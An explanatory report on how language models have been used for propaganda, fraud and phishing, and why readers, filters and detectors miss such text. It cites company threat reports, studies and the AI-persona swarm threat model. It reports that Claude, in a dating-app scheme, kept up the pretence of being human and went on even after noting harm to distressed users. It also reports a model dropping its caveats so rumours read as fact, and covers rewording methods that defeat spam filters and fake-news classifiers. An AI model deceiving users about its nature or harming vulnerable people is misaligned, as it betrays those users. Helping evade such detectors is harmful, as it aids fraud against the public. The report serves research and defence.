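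The table below is calculated from the averages of Musser's ranges, which are 1.2 cents for a draft, 8.9 cents for checking it and 44 cents for a human writer. Each of the last three rows shows the effect of a single improvement.

| How the operator gets the posts | Cost per post | Cost of 10 million posts |
|---|---|---|
| People write them | 44 cents | $4.4 million |
| A model drafts, people check, 75% are usable | 13 cents | $1.3 million |
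| People check, 75% are usable, drafts cost a tenth as much | 12 cents | $1.2 million |
| People check, all drafts are usable | 10 cents | $1.0 million |
| Nobody checks, and every draft goes out | 1.2 cents | $0.12 million |

Models have become cheaper and more reliable since 2023. Cheaper drafts (a lower *c*) save little, because drafts were already a small part of the cost. A higher *p* saves somewhat more, but *p* can't rise above 100%. An operator saves the most when a model is reliable enough that they stop checking its drafts, which removes *r*. An operator who only wants to bury other people's posts could have skipped the checking even in 2023, since the quality of each post hardly matters.

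Safety training, by contrast, lowers *p* for anyone whose requests the model refuses, because a refusal contains no usable text. Better models don't directly change *h*, the cost of a human writer.

A company that runs a model can also raise the operator's costs by detecting misuse and closing accounts. Musser assumed that each closure would take up half an hour to two hours of a worker's time. If human writers were the only alternative, the company would have to catch about 4% of drafts to make its model not worth using. But if the operator can switch to an open-weight model that is 90% as reliable, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million posts, as long as both models produce usable text more than half the time.

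Musser's model covers only the cost of writing, not the cost of running fake accounts or getting posts in front of people. Musser notes that maintaining the accounts often costs more than the content. If writing were a fifth of an operation's budget, a 70% cut in the cost of writing would reduce the total by only 14%.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly, a website run by a Russian influence operation, posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Most of its articles were there to make it look genuine, and the operators placed fabricated stories among them. Tens of thousands of people repeated one of these on social media, a false claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analysed 22,889 of the site's articles from April to November 2023 to find out what changed when it adopted AI.

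They could date the change closely because the site had been copying other people's work. Until 20 September 2023, every story matched one on a few other websites word for word, except for replacements such as the outlet's name. From that day, searches for passages from its stories found no matches, but many of the stories still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as an article published elsewhere on the same day. One of the first new articles also contained a leftover notice that it had been generated with GPT-3.

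After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Wack and colleagues left the two months before the switch out of the comparison, because output had dropped then and including them would have exaggerated the rise. They can't rule out that something else changed at the same time, such as the number of staff.

Savings on writing don't explain the increase well, since the operators had been pasting in articles rather than paying people to write them. They may instead have saved time choosing stories. Leftover text in some articles shows that a model had scored possible source stories for importance.

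The site also changed its sources. Before the switch, it relied mainly on outlets that already had the slant it wanted, such as The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. Afterwards, it mostly used Fox News and various Russian state media. The operators no longer had to find articles that were already slanted, because a model could translate the Russian ones and add the desired cynicism about the US government to the American ones.

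Wack and colleagues measured the range of topics with entropy, which is higher when a text is spread across more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. They describe this as almost double, but it is closer to 1.6 times. Because they averaged the entropy of individual articles, the figure measures how many topics a typical article mixes. A site that covered a hundred subjects in a hundred single-subject articles would score zero. The change of sources is therefore better evidence that the site's range grew.

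The mix of subjects changed. A classifier scored articles from June and October for whether they mentioned guns, and the average score rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October. Scores for crime also rose, while those for US domestic news fell. The war in Gaza began in October, but the increases for guns and crime remained after the researchers adjusted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

To test quality, they surveyed 880 American adults using 20 of the site's articles about the war in Ukraine, 10 from before the switch and 10 from after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers' ratings of the website's credibility differed by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could easily be due to chance.

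The operators thus produced far more articles with no measurable loss of quality compared with text from established outlets. But a modest decline could go undetected in a sample of 20 articles on one subject. The survey also gave people the articles to read, so it can't show whether the extra output brought the site more visitors.

### Many wordings of one message

Repetition helps a propagandist, because people tend to rate a claim as truer after seeing it several times. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) describes how campaigns have exploited it by repeatedly posting one handwritten message from many accounts. But anyone who notices the same sentences under 50 names will suspect that one person is behind them.

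A language model can reword the message for each account, which keeps the repetition but removes the identical sentences that duplicate detection relies on. It can also avoid the stilted phrasing and badly translated idioms that, Musser notes, have helped investigators recognise foreign operations.

Varying the wording also changes how recipients count messages. A council that receives 300 identical emails against closing a swimming pool will probably treat them as a petition. If one email is about a grandchild's lessons, another about a bad hip and a third about the school gala, the emails look like the work of 300 people who each cared enough to write. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, makes this point in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, and argues that public consultation depends on people having to make some effort, which AI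 can reduce to zero.

### Floods of public comments

Cabaldon was responding to a case in Southern California. In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, the region's air pollution authority, voted on rules to discourage gas furnaces and gas water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, although most agenda items attract only a handful of comments. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

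The emails came through CiviClick, a company that sells an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. CiviClick's website offers AI help with writing custom letters instead of the usual form letter.

The authority's staff became suspicious. They examined the emails' language and metadata, and asked about 175 of the senders whether they had sent a comment. Only five replied, of whom two said yes and three said they knew nothing about it. The authority did not definitively conclude that AI had written the emails. Planning Magazine reports that the authority is considering a system requiring human verification for every comment.

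Three of the five replies were denials, which shows that something went wrong, but five replies are too few to show how often. CiviClick's chief executive said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people. If 4% of them had agreed to send a message, that would account for 20,000 emails, so many of the emails could be genuine. Nobody has established how the campaign used AI.

The campaign's effect on the vote is also uncertain. Insiders at the authority thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. But a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and the consultant who ran the campaign said almost 40 local governments opposed the rules.

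A dispute in New Mexico shows how much a campaign can do without AI. *New Mexico AG finds 'substantial share' of Project Jupiter public comments* (Bowling, 2026) describes the state attorney general's review of 17,419 comments on an air quality permit for a data centre. About 60% were copies of one form letter supporting the permit. Another 4,700, mostly opposing it, came from 17 internet addresses. One computer had sent 22 comments in the names of officials and organisations, and several of those officials said they had not authorised them.

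The attorney general asked the state's environment department to set the suspect comments aside, mark them as unverified and consider reopening the consultation if it could not verify them. KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026) reports that the department had already changed its online comment system in August. The review did not find that AI had written any of the comments. If the organisers had used a model to reword the form letter, the copies would have been harder to spot, but 4,700 comments from 17 addresses would have stood out just as much.

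California has since excluded AI systems from the definition of a "person" in several laws on open meetings and public records. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) records that Cabaldon's bill making this change became law on 30 September. The final votes were 74–0 and 37–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026).

Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they objected that it would put up barriers to participation without doing much about fraud. They have a point about fraud. An agency can ignore a comment it knows a machine submitted, but in the Southern California case the emails carried people's names, and the authority couldn't tell which of those people had agreed to them.

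Bulk text also takes up its readers' time, even when nobody is trying to deceive them. The formula for a usable text includes the writer's costs but not the recipient's time. In Ireland, the office that hears appeals over requests for environmental information stopped accepting appeals by email, partly because of long AI-written submissions full of errors and irrelevant references. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) quotes one official's worry that staff might miss or misread the actual appeal.

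People must now write to the office by post or through its web form, which limits the number of words. Staff realised that applicants could still paste AI text into the form. The office said it had no evidence of automated appeals, and each appeal costs €50, so the long submissions probably came from people with real complaints.

Other public bodies report similar problems. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* describes 84 cases in 11 countries, including planning objections, information requests and court claims. In each case, a public body or a credible observer blamed AI for a surge. This is weaker evidence than a count of the people who used it. Some of the increase may be welcome if it comes from people who had a good case but previously found the letter too hard to write.

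### Swarms of AI personas

One burst of messages may be enough to influence a consultation. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) are more concerned about fake people who stay active over time. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal in different styles, adapt to how people respond, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

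Suppose someone wants to turn a town against a planned tram line. The swarm's accounts might spend months discussing football and recipes in local groups before a few of them start to complain about the tram. The software records which complaints get replies, other accounts reword and repeat those, and all the accounts like each other's posts. Residents may conclude that most of their neighbours oppose the tram, although one person runs all the accounts.

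Schroeder and colleagues call this synthetic consensus. They argue that what peers seem to think changes people's opinions more than evidence does. Agreement among a thousand strangers is informative only if they made up their minds independently, and a swarm fakes that independence.

The paper forecasts from existing capabilities and doesn't measure a working swarm. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms conditional and expect them mainly where platforms reward engagement and do little to verify who is posting. They also mention trends that could limit the damage, such as people moving to smaller communities and relying more on verified news outlets.

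Sceptics reply that propagandists were never short of text, and that writing more doesn't help if nobody has time to read it. *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* argues that generative AI gives propagandists "a cost reduction, not new capabilities". Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the 2024 elections and found that the large effects people had predicted did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. OpenAI has also found that operators who used its models to write comments in batches got little engagement.

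Russia's campaign around the 2016 US election supports the sceptics. It employed 400 people and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. But Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that on Twitter, researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout, and 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content. More posts would probably have reached mostly the same people.

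Schroeder and colleagues draw a different lesson from 2016. They blame the human teams, which were expensive, slow and unable to test many versions of a message. A swarm could use its spare capacity to compete for attention by finding receptive groups, joining them and learning what they respond to. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that text alone achieves little. But politicians, advertisers and ordinary users want the same attention and can use the same tools, so a swarm's advantage might not last.

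The evidence so far can't settle the disagreement. The 2024 elections are a poor test of what a swarm could do now, because today's agents are much more capable. But nobody has shown that a swarm can hold the attention of a real community for long. A useful experiment would measure whether people who share a forum with swarm accounts come to overestimate how many others hold the promoted view, since the whole argument depends on that step.

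Scarce attention also protects some readers less than others. Officials may have to read every comment, however many arrive. Software that collects web pages to train language models isn't limited by attention. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which has copied articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and have few human visitors. They infer that the sites are mainly meant for this software, to get the network's claims into future models' training text.

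## What have scammers and propagandists actually done with language models?

Scammers and propagandists have used language models mainly to translate, imitate other people's writing styles and produce text in bulk. In at least one large fraud, a model also held most of the conversations with victims. Much of the propaganda reached few people, and how much the scams earned is largely unknown.

The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which investigate misuse of their models and publish reports on some of the accounts they ban.

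### A dating scam run like a sales office

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) divides a typical scam into three stages. The "ping" is the first contact, the "zing" stirs up emotion, and the "sting" takes the money. A network that OpenAI places in Cambodia used ChatGPT in all three stages.

For the ping, the scammers had ChatGPT write advertisements for a fake dating service. They paid to show these to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram, a messaging app.

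There, a mixture of automated software and people using ChatGPT kept up the flirtation. A "mentor" then sent emotionally manipulative messages, written and translated by ChatGPT, that pressed each man to pay for a series of increasingly expensive "missions", such as supporting a chosen woman in a competition or paying a hotel deposit.

The scammers invented fees for the sting. In one letter, they demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a made-up data-processing error. (OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but it was closer to $1,200.) Once a victim had sent as much as they could, the scammers blocked them.

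Much of the network's other use of ChatGPT was for office work, such as translating between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff and drafting daily reports that listed the target amount for each victim's final payment. At least one worker, who gave their occupation as "scammer", asked for tax advice.

The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI considers the targeted advertisements a key reason people responded.

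### Lawyers who don't exist

Another network, also probably in Cambodia, targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. It invented at least six law firms that offered to recover the losses, and it impersonated real lawyers and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. According to ASIS International, an association for security professionals, the FBI received more than 10,500 complaints about such recovery scams in 2025, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion.

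These scammers most often used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from victims, sometimes asking for "American English" or a lawyer's style. They promised to charge victims nothing until they had recovered all the money, then asked for a 15% "service fee" in advance. They also used ChatGPT to help make fake bar association cards and confidentiality agreements, which discouraged victims from asking anyone else for advice.

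The scammers' offer was a false promise, one of the eight manipulative cues, but its tone was professional. That tone might have reassured a victim who had learned to distrust threats and deadlines.

### Thousands of invented dates

In 2025, Anthropic reported on a Telegram bot that wrote dating-app messages for scammers to send. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a much larger case in which the model talked to the victims directly.

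A studio in China built more than 20 dating apps and advertised that everyone on them was human. About three quarters of the profiles belonged to characters played by Claude. Anthropic found that more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. They exchanged about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most 94 per person. The targets were in the United States and had to buy in-app coins to keep chatting after they used up their allowance.

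The remaining profiles belonged to real people whom the studio paid per message, video call and social media follow. They did what Claude could not, which helped convince doubtful users that the apps were genuine. Another company's model suggested three replies for these workers to choose from.

This goes further than anything the insiders in the romance-baiting study described, although the studio was selling chat time rather than persuading people to invest their savings.

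According to Anthropic, the system prompt looked like one for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single conversation revealed how the studio made its money. The prompt contained one warning sign, an instruction never to admit to being automated. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few, including some in which users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, it identified the harm in its written reasoning but continued anyway.

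### Posing as ordinary Americans

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to users in China.

One group seems to have worked for a private technology company with provincial government clients. Its members wrote prompts in Chinese asking for comments that sounded like Americans from various backgrounds complaining that data centres were raising household electricity bills. Fake accounts posted the comments on X with links to genuine news stories. The group also posed as Chinese immigrants, workers, students, mothers, clerks and investors living in the United States. In these roles, it urged a former Chinese police officer there to expose the country's "dark side".

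The other group criticised American tariffs and technology policy. Its members often asked for a set number of short comments in a colloquial tone. One called their accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform.

ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li. But it wrote the complaints about electricity bills, which is unsurprising because many Americans sincerely have the same complaint. The deception was about who was speaking, which is hard for a model to detect from a request for a short complaint about a bill.

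OpenAI depends on data centres, so it has an interest in how the public sees criticism of them. It found no sign that the operators had changed public opinion, and it accepts that they were exploiting existing concerns.

### A think tank made of other people's articles

In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a Russian campaign to promote the International Burke Institute, a website that claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel. The site published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English and told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian.

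They had built the website without ChatGPT and with much less care. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One was an article on migration that Kate Hooper had co-written. The site credited it to Kate Howell, an Australian food scientist, and used her photograph.

Another article mentioned Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", and Germans called this government the traffic-light coalition after its parties' colours. A current language model would probably have translated the word correctly, so the clue might have disappeared if the operators had used ChatGPT for the articles too. But using ChatGPT also exposed them, because OpenAI discovered the institute by investigating the operators' social media posts.

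### Influence for hire

Anthropic's first threat report, in March 2025, described a business that ran influence campaigns for clients. Its September 2026 report describes a network of about 70 fake news websites, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 300 accounts on X promoted them.

Like the operators of DC Weekly, the agency used a model to rewrite real news with a political slant. But it had no consistent politics, and sometimes had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite slants for different audiences. Anthropic suspects that paying customers chose each site's side, but could not identify them.

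A marketer in Kenya asked Claude for political tweets in batches of exactly 50, written to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people, and used the same template to promote shops. Marketers like this one don't need new skills to move into propaganda, since faking enthusiasm takes much the same work for a politician as for a shop.

State media also used Claude to edit copy. In one Russian case, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the caveats and present everything as confirmed. This changed only a few words but made rumours look like facts.

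### What the operators asked for

The table lists some of the writing styles that the two companies say operators requested.

| Operation | Style requested | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Fake law firms, Cambodia | American English, or a lawyer's style | OpenAI |
| Fake consultancy writing to US officials, China | Concise and professional, with urgent subject lines | OpenAI |
| Comments on US tariffs, China | Short and colloquial | OpenAI |
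| Burke Institute, Russia | No clues that the writer was Russian | OpenAI |
| Articles on African politics, Russia | Like a human journalist | OpenAI |
| Political tweets, Kenya | Like spontaneous public comment | Anthropic |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | "Hot and aggressive", and simple enough for villagers | Anthropic |
| Impersonation of an Iranian activist | Copied from about 8,400 of the activist's posts | Anthropic |

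Only the fake consultancy and the Bangladeshi operator asked for text that used pressure or strong emotion. The others mostly wanted text that would seem to come from someone else. This fits the phishing experiments, in which people cited trust and relevance more often than urgency. But the companies chose which requests to describe, so we can't tell from the table how common each kind is.

Impersonating the activist may have been the most dangerous of these. People whom Anthropic links to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude copy the activist's style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know about the impersonation. The group also compiled profiles of people inside Iran, including their arrest histories.

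### A refusal that didn't stop the campaign

In October 2025, a user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, so the operators had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

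The user's other reports described many more of these "cyber special operations". They mentioned 300 operators in one province, similar teams elsewhere, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese open-weight models running on the operators' own computers.

According to the reports, besides writing posts, operators filed false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended, spread a fake obituary of a living dissident, and posed as American immigration officials to intimidate another.

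Most of the posts seem to have reached few people. One report counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (0.3%) received more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI found that no video on a YouTube channel attacking Takaichi had more than four views.

But harassment can work without a large audience if its target sees it. The user claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up. OpenAI matched several of the user's claims to activity online but could not check many others, and officials who report on their own work have a reason to exaggerate.

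### How far the propaganda spread

Both companies rate influence operations on the *Breakout Scale*, a framework from the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation. The scale has six categories, based on how far an operation's content spreads beyond where it started. The table gives simplified definitions and the ratings from the four reports.

| Category | How far the content spread | Operations |
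|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, with no spread beyond the operation | Chinese comments on data centres and tariffs; Kenyan tweets |
| Two | Several platforms, but no real communities | French agency's news sites; a Turkish company's fake accounts in Malaysia; impersonation of the Iranian activist |
| Three | Several platforms, with some spread to real communities | Burke Institute; comments linked to Rybar, a Russian network; Iranian state propaganda; Bangladeshi fake news; a United Arab Emirates campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood |
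| Four | Into mainstream media | Russian articles on African politics; a campaign defending an alleged cult leader in Argentina; Russian propaganda on a Central African radio station |
| Five and six | Wider still, up to effects on policy | None |

OpenAI rated the June operation Category One because it found activity on only one platform and little or no engagement with most of the posts.

A higher category doesn't necessarily mean a larger audience. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, but OpenAI put its operation at the top of Category Three because no mainstream outlet repeated the content. The articles on African politics reached Category Four because news websites published them under the name of an academic who doesn't seem to exist. One of that operation's Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers, and three others had almost none.

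The ratings also involve judgement. Anthropic gave the Malaysian operation a Two because it found no sign of spread to real communities. It gave the Bangladeshi operation a Three, although it found no evidence of a wider audience there either.

None of the categories measures whether anyone changed their mind, but they do show that access to an audience matters a great deal. In one batch of tweets linked to Rybar, a user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and six different accounts posted six of them. The most popular, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views, while the least popular, posted by an account with 827 followers, got 57. The tweets weren't identical, but differences in wording are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

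Anthropic likewise found that propaganda reached the most real people when state media distributed it. The Central African station broadcast its content every day on FM radio, so its operators didn't have to build an audience online.

### Sloppy emails, or a bigger threat?

Email security companies see far more phishing than AI developers do, but they also sell protection against it, and they disagree about what AI has changed. Proofpoint, one of the largest, has published evidence for both sides of that disagreement.

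*Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports a talk by the researcher Selena Larson, who used the term "AI slop" for errors by criminals who rely too heavily on AI. One group used to send sophisticated emails in the name of US government bodies. Since it adopted AI, its messages often haven't matched their subject lines or attachments, and some have had no text. Its AI-built websites also look alike, which makes them easier to recognise.

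Larson added that perfect grammar can make a message less believable, because real people make mistakes. Proofpoint's blog post *2026: The Year of AI Slop* (4 December 2026) describes the reality as "much sloppier" than warnings about AI-assisted criminals suggest.

By contrast, Proofpoint warns in a sales brief that AI-assisted threats are harder for users to identify. It also says that email threats aimed at its customers grew by 94% in 2025, but that figure doesn't show how much of the growth AI caused. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) describes both AI-written phishing that avoids familiar warning signs and Proofpoint's method for detecting it.

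Another security company, Kaseya, goes further, saying that AI-generated phishing "became the baseline" in 2025, according to ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year*. Kaseya also has products to sell, and its claim depends on being able to tell which phishing emails AI wrote.

Anthropic found signs of growing automation in phishing. A Russian-speaking espionage group used Claude to register web addresses, set up servers, send phishing emails and watch for successful break-ins, while its members mainly adjusted the instructions. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

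Both accounts could be true. Larson accepts that AI has made campaigns faster and larger, and a criminal who sends many more emails may check each one less. Operators of bulk propaganda likewise save the most by not checking drafts. If sending an email costs almost nothing, a campaign could still be profitable with a fair number of blank emails.

Sloppy emails are also the easiest to attribute to AI. A blank message or a mismatched attachment suggests careless automation, while a well-written AI email looks like one a competent person wrote. Proofpoint's examples therefore show that some criminals use AI badly, but they can't show that most do.

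### What the FBI counts

The FBI's annual report on internet crime included AI for the first time in its 2025 figures. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Those were 2.2% of the 1,008,597 complaints the FBI received and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

The average loss was about $40,000 in complaints that mentioned AI and $20,000 in the rest. This doesn't show that AI doubles what a fraudster can take, because investment scams tend to cause large losses with or without AI, and they accounted for about 71% of the AI-related losses ($632 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*) but only about 41% of all losses.

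The figures depend on what victims notice and report. A victim may realise later that a video of a celebrity was fake, but they have little reason to suspect that a model wrote a polite email from a supplier. The figures also cover much more than text. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists fake social media profiles, cloned voices, identity documents and videos.

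The FBI acknowledges that its AI figures may be too low. According to IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, victims lost $3 billion in 2025 to business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment, and $929 million to romance scams. Criminals could have used language models in many of these crimes without the victims knowing, and some victims may have wrongly blamed AI. The true figure for AI-written fraud could be far from $893 million, and one year of data is not enough to show a trend.

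### What the developers can't see

The companies' reports are good evidence that people have used models in certain ways, but poor evidence of how common each use is. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. That selection could leave out many scammers who use Claude for routine tasks such as correcting their spelling. The nine influence cases and one fraud case in its September report therefore don't show that influence operations are more common than fraud.

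Each company also sees only what people do with its own models. The dating-app studio used several companies' models for different jobs, and a Russian operator who used ChatGPT also worked with Google's Gemini. No developer can monitor open-weight models, and OpenAI only learned that Chinese police were using them because one user mentioned them to ChatGPT.

The published cases may overrepresent careless operators, such as those who tell a chatbot that they work as scammers, because people who conceal their purpose well are less likely to appear in them. Some investigations began with a lead from Meta, a tip from researchers who track Russia's Wagner group, or a warning from OpenAI to Anthropic, which suggests that the companies' own checks don't catch everything.

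The same bias affects the finding that most propaganda reaches few people. Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so the bans partly explain their low reach. More successful operations might use other models or remain undetected. But companies have a reason to publish their most striking cases, and even these mostly had little visible effect.

The companies have commercial interests too. A developer can use a threat report to show customers and governments that it is vigilant, and to support arguments against foreign competitors or open-weight models. These interests may influence which cases a company publishes, but they are no reason to dismiss the cases, since outsiders can check many of the websites and posts.

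A better estimate would come from taking a random sample of scam messages or propaganda posts and counting how many a model wrote. That would require a reliable way to recognise machine-written text.

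## Why do readers, filters and detectors miss such text?

Readers, mail filters and fake-news classifiers have long relied on clues such as bad spelling, copied templates and lurid wording. A language model spells correctly, can word every copy differently and writes soberly on request, so its text lacks these clues. Detectors of machine-written text have recently become very accurate on long texts written entirely by a model, but they are less reliable on text that a person and a model wrote together. Even a perfect detector would be a poor way to find fraud, because so many honest people now write with models.

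### Readers look for mistakes

Many people check suspicious emails for errors and odd phrasing. This helps against a fraudster who writes the victim's language badly, but model-written emails rarely have these flaws. Columbia Engineering quotes the lead author on a 2025 study of malicious email as saying that attackers mainly use AI to reduce typos and grammatical errors rather than to change their strategies.

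Most people also can't tell whether a machine wrote a text. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked 1,054 people to rate pieces of news on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". Machine and human texts got almost the same ratings, and the average rating for each of the six models' texts was close to the middle of the scale.

This is weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests. About 98% of the texts came from models, so probably only around 50 of the 2,318 ratings were of human writing. The models were old, and the newest was GPT-4o from 2024. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, because it reports that everyone rated at least five texts, which would make at least 5,270 ratings.

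In earlier experiments with older models, people also struggled to recognize AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes one in which 4,600 people judged self-introductions and were right 50% to 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. People who use language models for writing every day, however, identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to the wording that gave it away.

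People are better at recognising phishing than at recognising machine-written text. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), 30 people each sorted 146 synthetic workplace emails into phishing and legitimate. They correctly classified 88.8% of the legitimate emails and 74.7% of the phishing emails. They missed about a quarter of the phishing even though looking for it was their only task, so people busy with other work would probably miss more.

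Tailored emails may be even harder to spot. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, one group rated spear phishing written by models and another rated real phishing that people had reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition. The models' emails seemed less suspicious, but the comparison favoured them because somebody had already found the real emails suspicious enough to report. A more useful result is that, among the models' 35 emails, those that were more personalised or had more credible senders aroused less suspicion.

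### Filters look for what they have seen before

A mail filter uses signals the reader never sees. It can check the sending server and the links against lists of known bad ones, and compare the text with earlier junk mail. If thousands of people receive nearly the same message and a few report it, the filter can block the remaining copies. Matching copies this way works less well when a model has worded each one differently.

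Researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere found that attackers used language models to polish emails and to produce several versions of the same message. They estimated that by April 2025 models had written at least 51% of the spam in their dataset and 14% of the business email compromise messages.

The researchers worked with Barracuda, which sells email filtering. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) explains that they measured the detector's false alarm rate on emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, since people had presumably written those. That is a sensible check, but the rate could differ for newer emails.

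Rewording can defeat everyday filters. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites an earlier study in which Gmail's filter, Proofpoint and the open-source SpamAssassin were substantially worse at detecting emails that a model had rephrased. Udinmwen (November 2026) reported on a criminal toolkit that automatically rewrites messages that filters have blocked, in *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams*.

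Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested ten phishing detectors, five from universities and five from industry, on phishing text written by people and by language models. They scored the detectors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect sorting and 0 for chance. Nine of the ten scored lower on text from models. The best detector's score fell from 0.78 to 0.53, and the one that improved rose only from 0.22 to 0.27.

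The human and machine emails came from different datasets, which could explain part of the drop. Two other comparisons avoid this problem. When the researchers had the same 1,600 phishing messages reworded in three ways, the detectors' results depended significantly on the method. Results also changed when different models wrote emails from the same prompts. SecureNet, the best detector overall, caught only 7.4% of the phishing written by a DeepSeek model, while XGBoost caught 87.8%. Yet the two detectors had almost the same overall score on these emails, about 0.20, which suggests that XGBoost also flagged a lot of legitimate mail.

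Chen, Wu and colleagues also found a reason why tone has become a worse clue. When people wrote the emails, phishing used more persuasive language than ordinary mail did. This difference almost disappeared when models wrote them, because models make ordinary mail more persuasive too. A detector trained to flag warm, persuasive emails will therefore also flag ordinary emails written by models.

### Fake-news classifiers look for a sensational tone

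Some classifiers label news as real or fake from the text alone. They learn from examples, and in most collections the real news comes from sober outlets and the fake news from sensational ones. A classifier can therefore score well by learning the difference in tone, without learning to tell true claims from false ones.

In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (2023), Wu, Guo and Hooi ran an early systematic test of this weakness. They had GPT-3.5, now an old model, rewrite fake articles to sound like mainstream news and real articles to sound like a tabloid, while keeping the content. They then tested 13 classifiers on three collections: PolitiFact and LUN, which are mostly about politics, and GossipCop, which covers celebrities. Every classifier's F1 score fell on every collection, by between 3 and 38 points.

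To reduce the damage, the researchers built a classifier called SheepDog. They had a model rewrite each training article in a sober and a sensational style, and trained SheepDog to give the original and both rewrites the same verdict. They also trained it to predict reasons for calling an article fake, such as a lack of credible sources. The table compares SheepDog with RoBERTa, the ordinary language model they built it on. Each collection is half real and half fake, so guessing would score about 50.

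| Collection | RoBERTa, original articles | RoBERTa, restyled | SheepDog, original articles | SheepDog, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 87.4 | 76.2 | 88.4 | 81.0 |
| GossipCop | 74.1 | 71.0 | 75.8 | 74.5 |
| LUN | 82.1 | 52.5 | 93.0 | 85.6 |

Restyling the LUN articles lowered RoBERTa's score almost to chance. SheepDog recovered most of that loss, but less than half of the loss on PolitiFact. Nearly all the benefit came from the rewritten training articles. SheepDog scored only 53.3 on the restyled LUN articles without them, compared with 84.8 without the reasons.

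One of the other classifiers, a version of Meta's Llama 2, scored 32.6 on the restyled LUN articles, well below random guessing. It apparently relied so heavily on tone that the new styles reversed many of its classifications.

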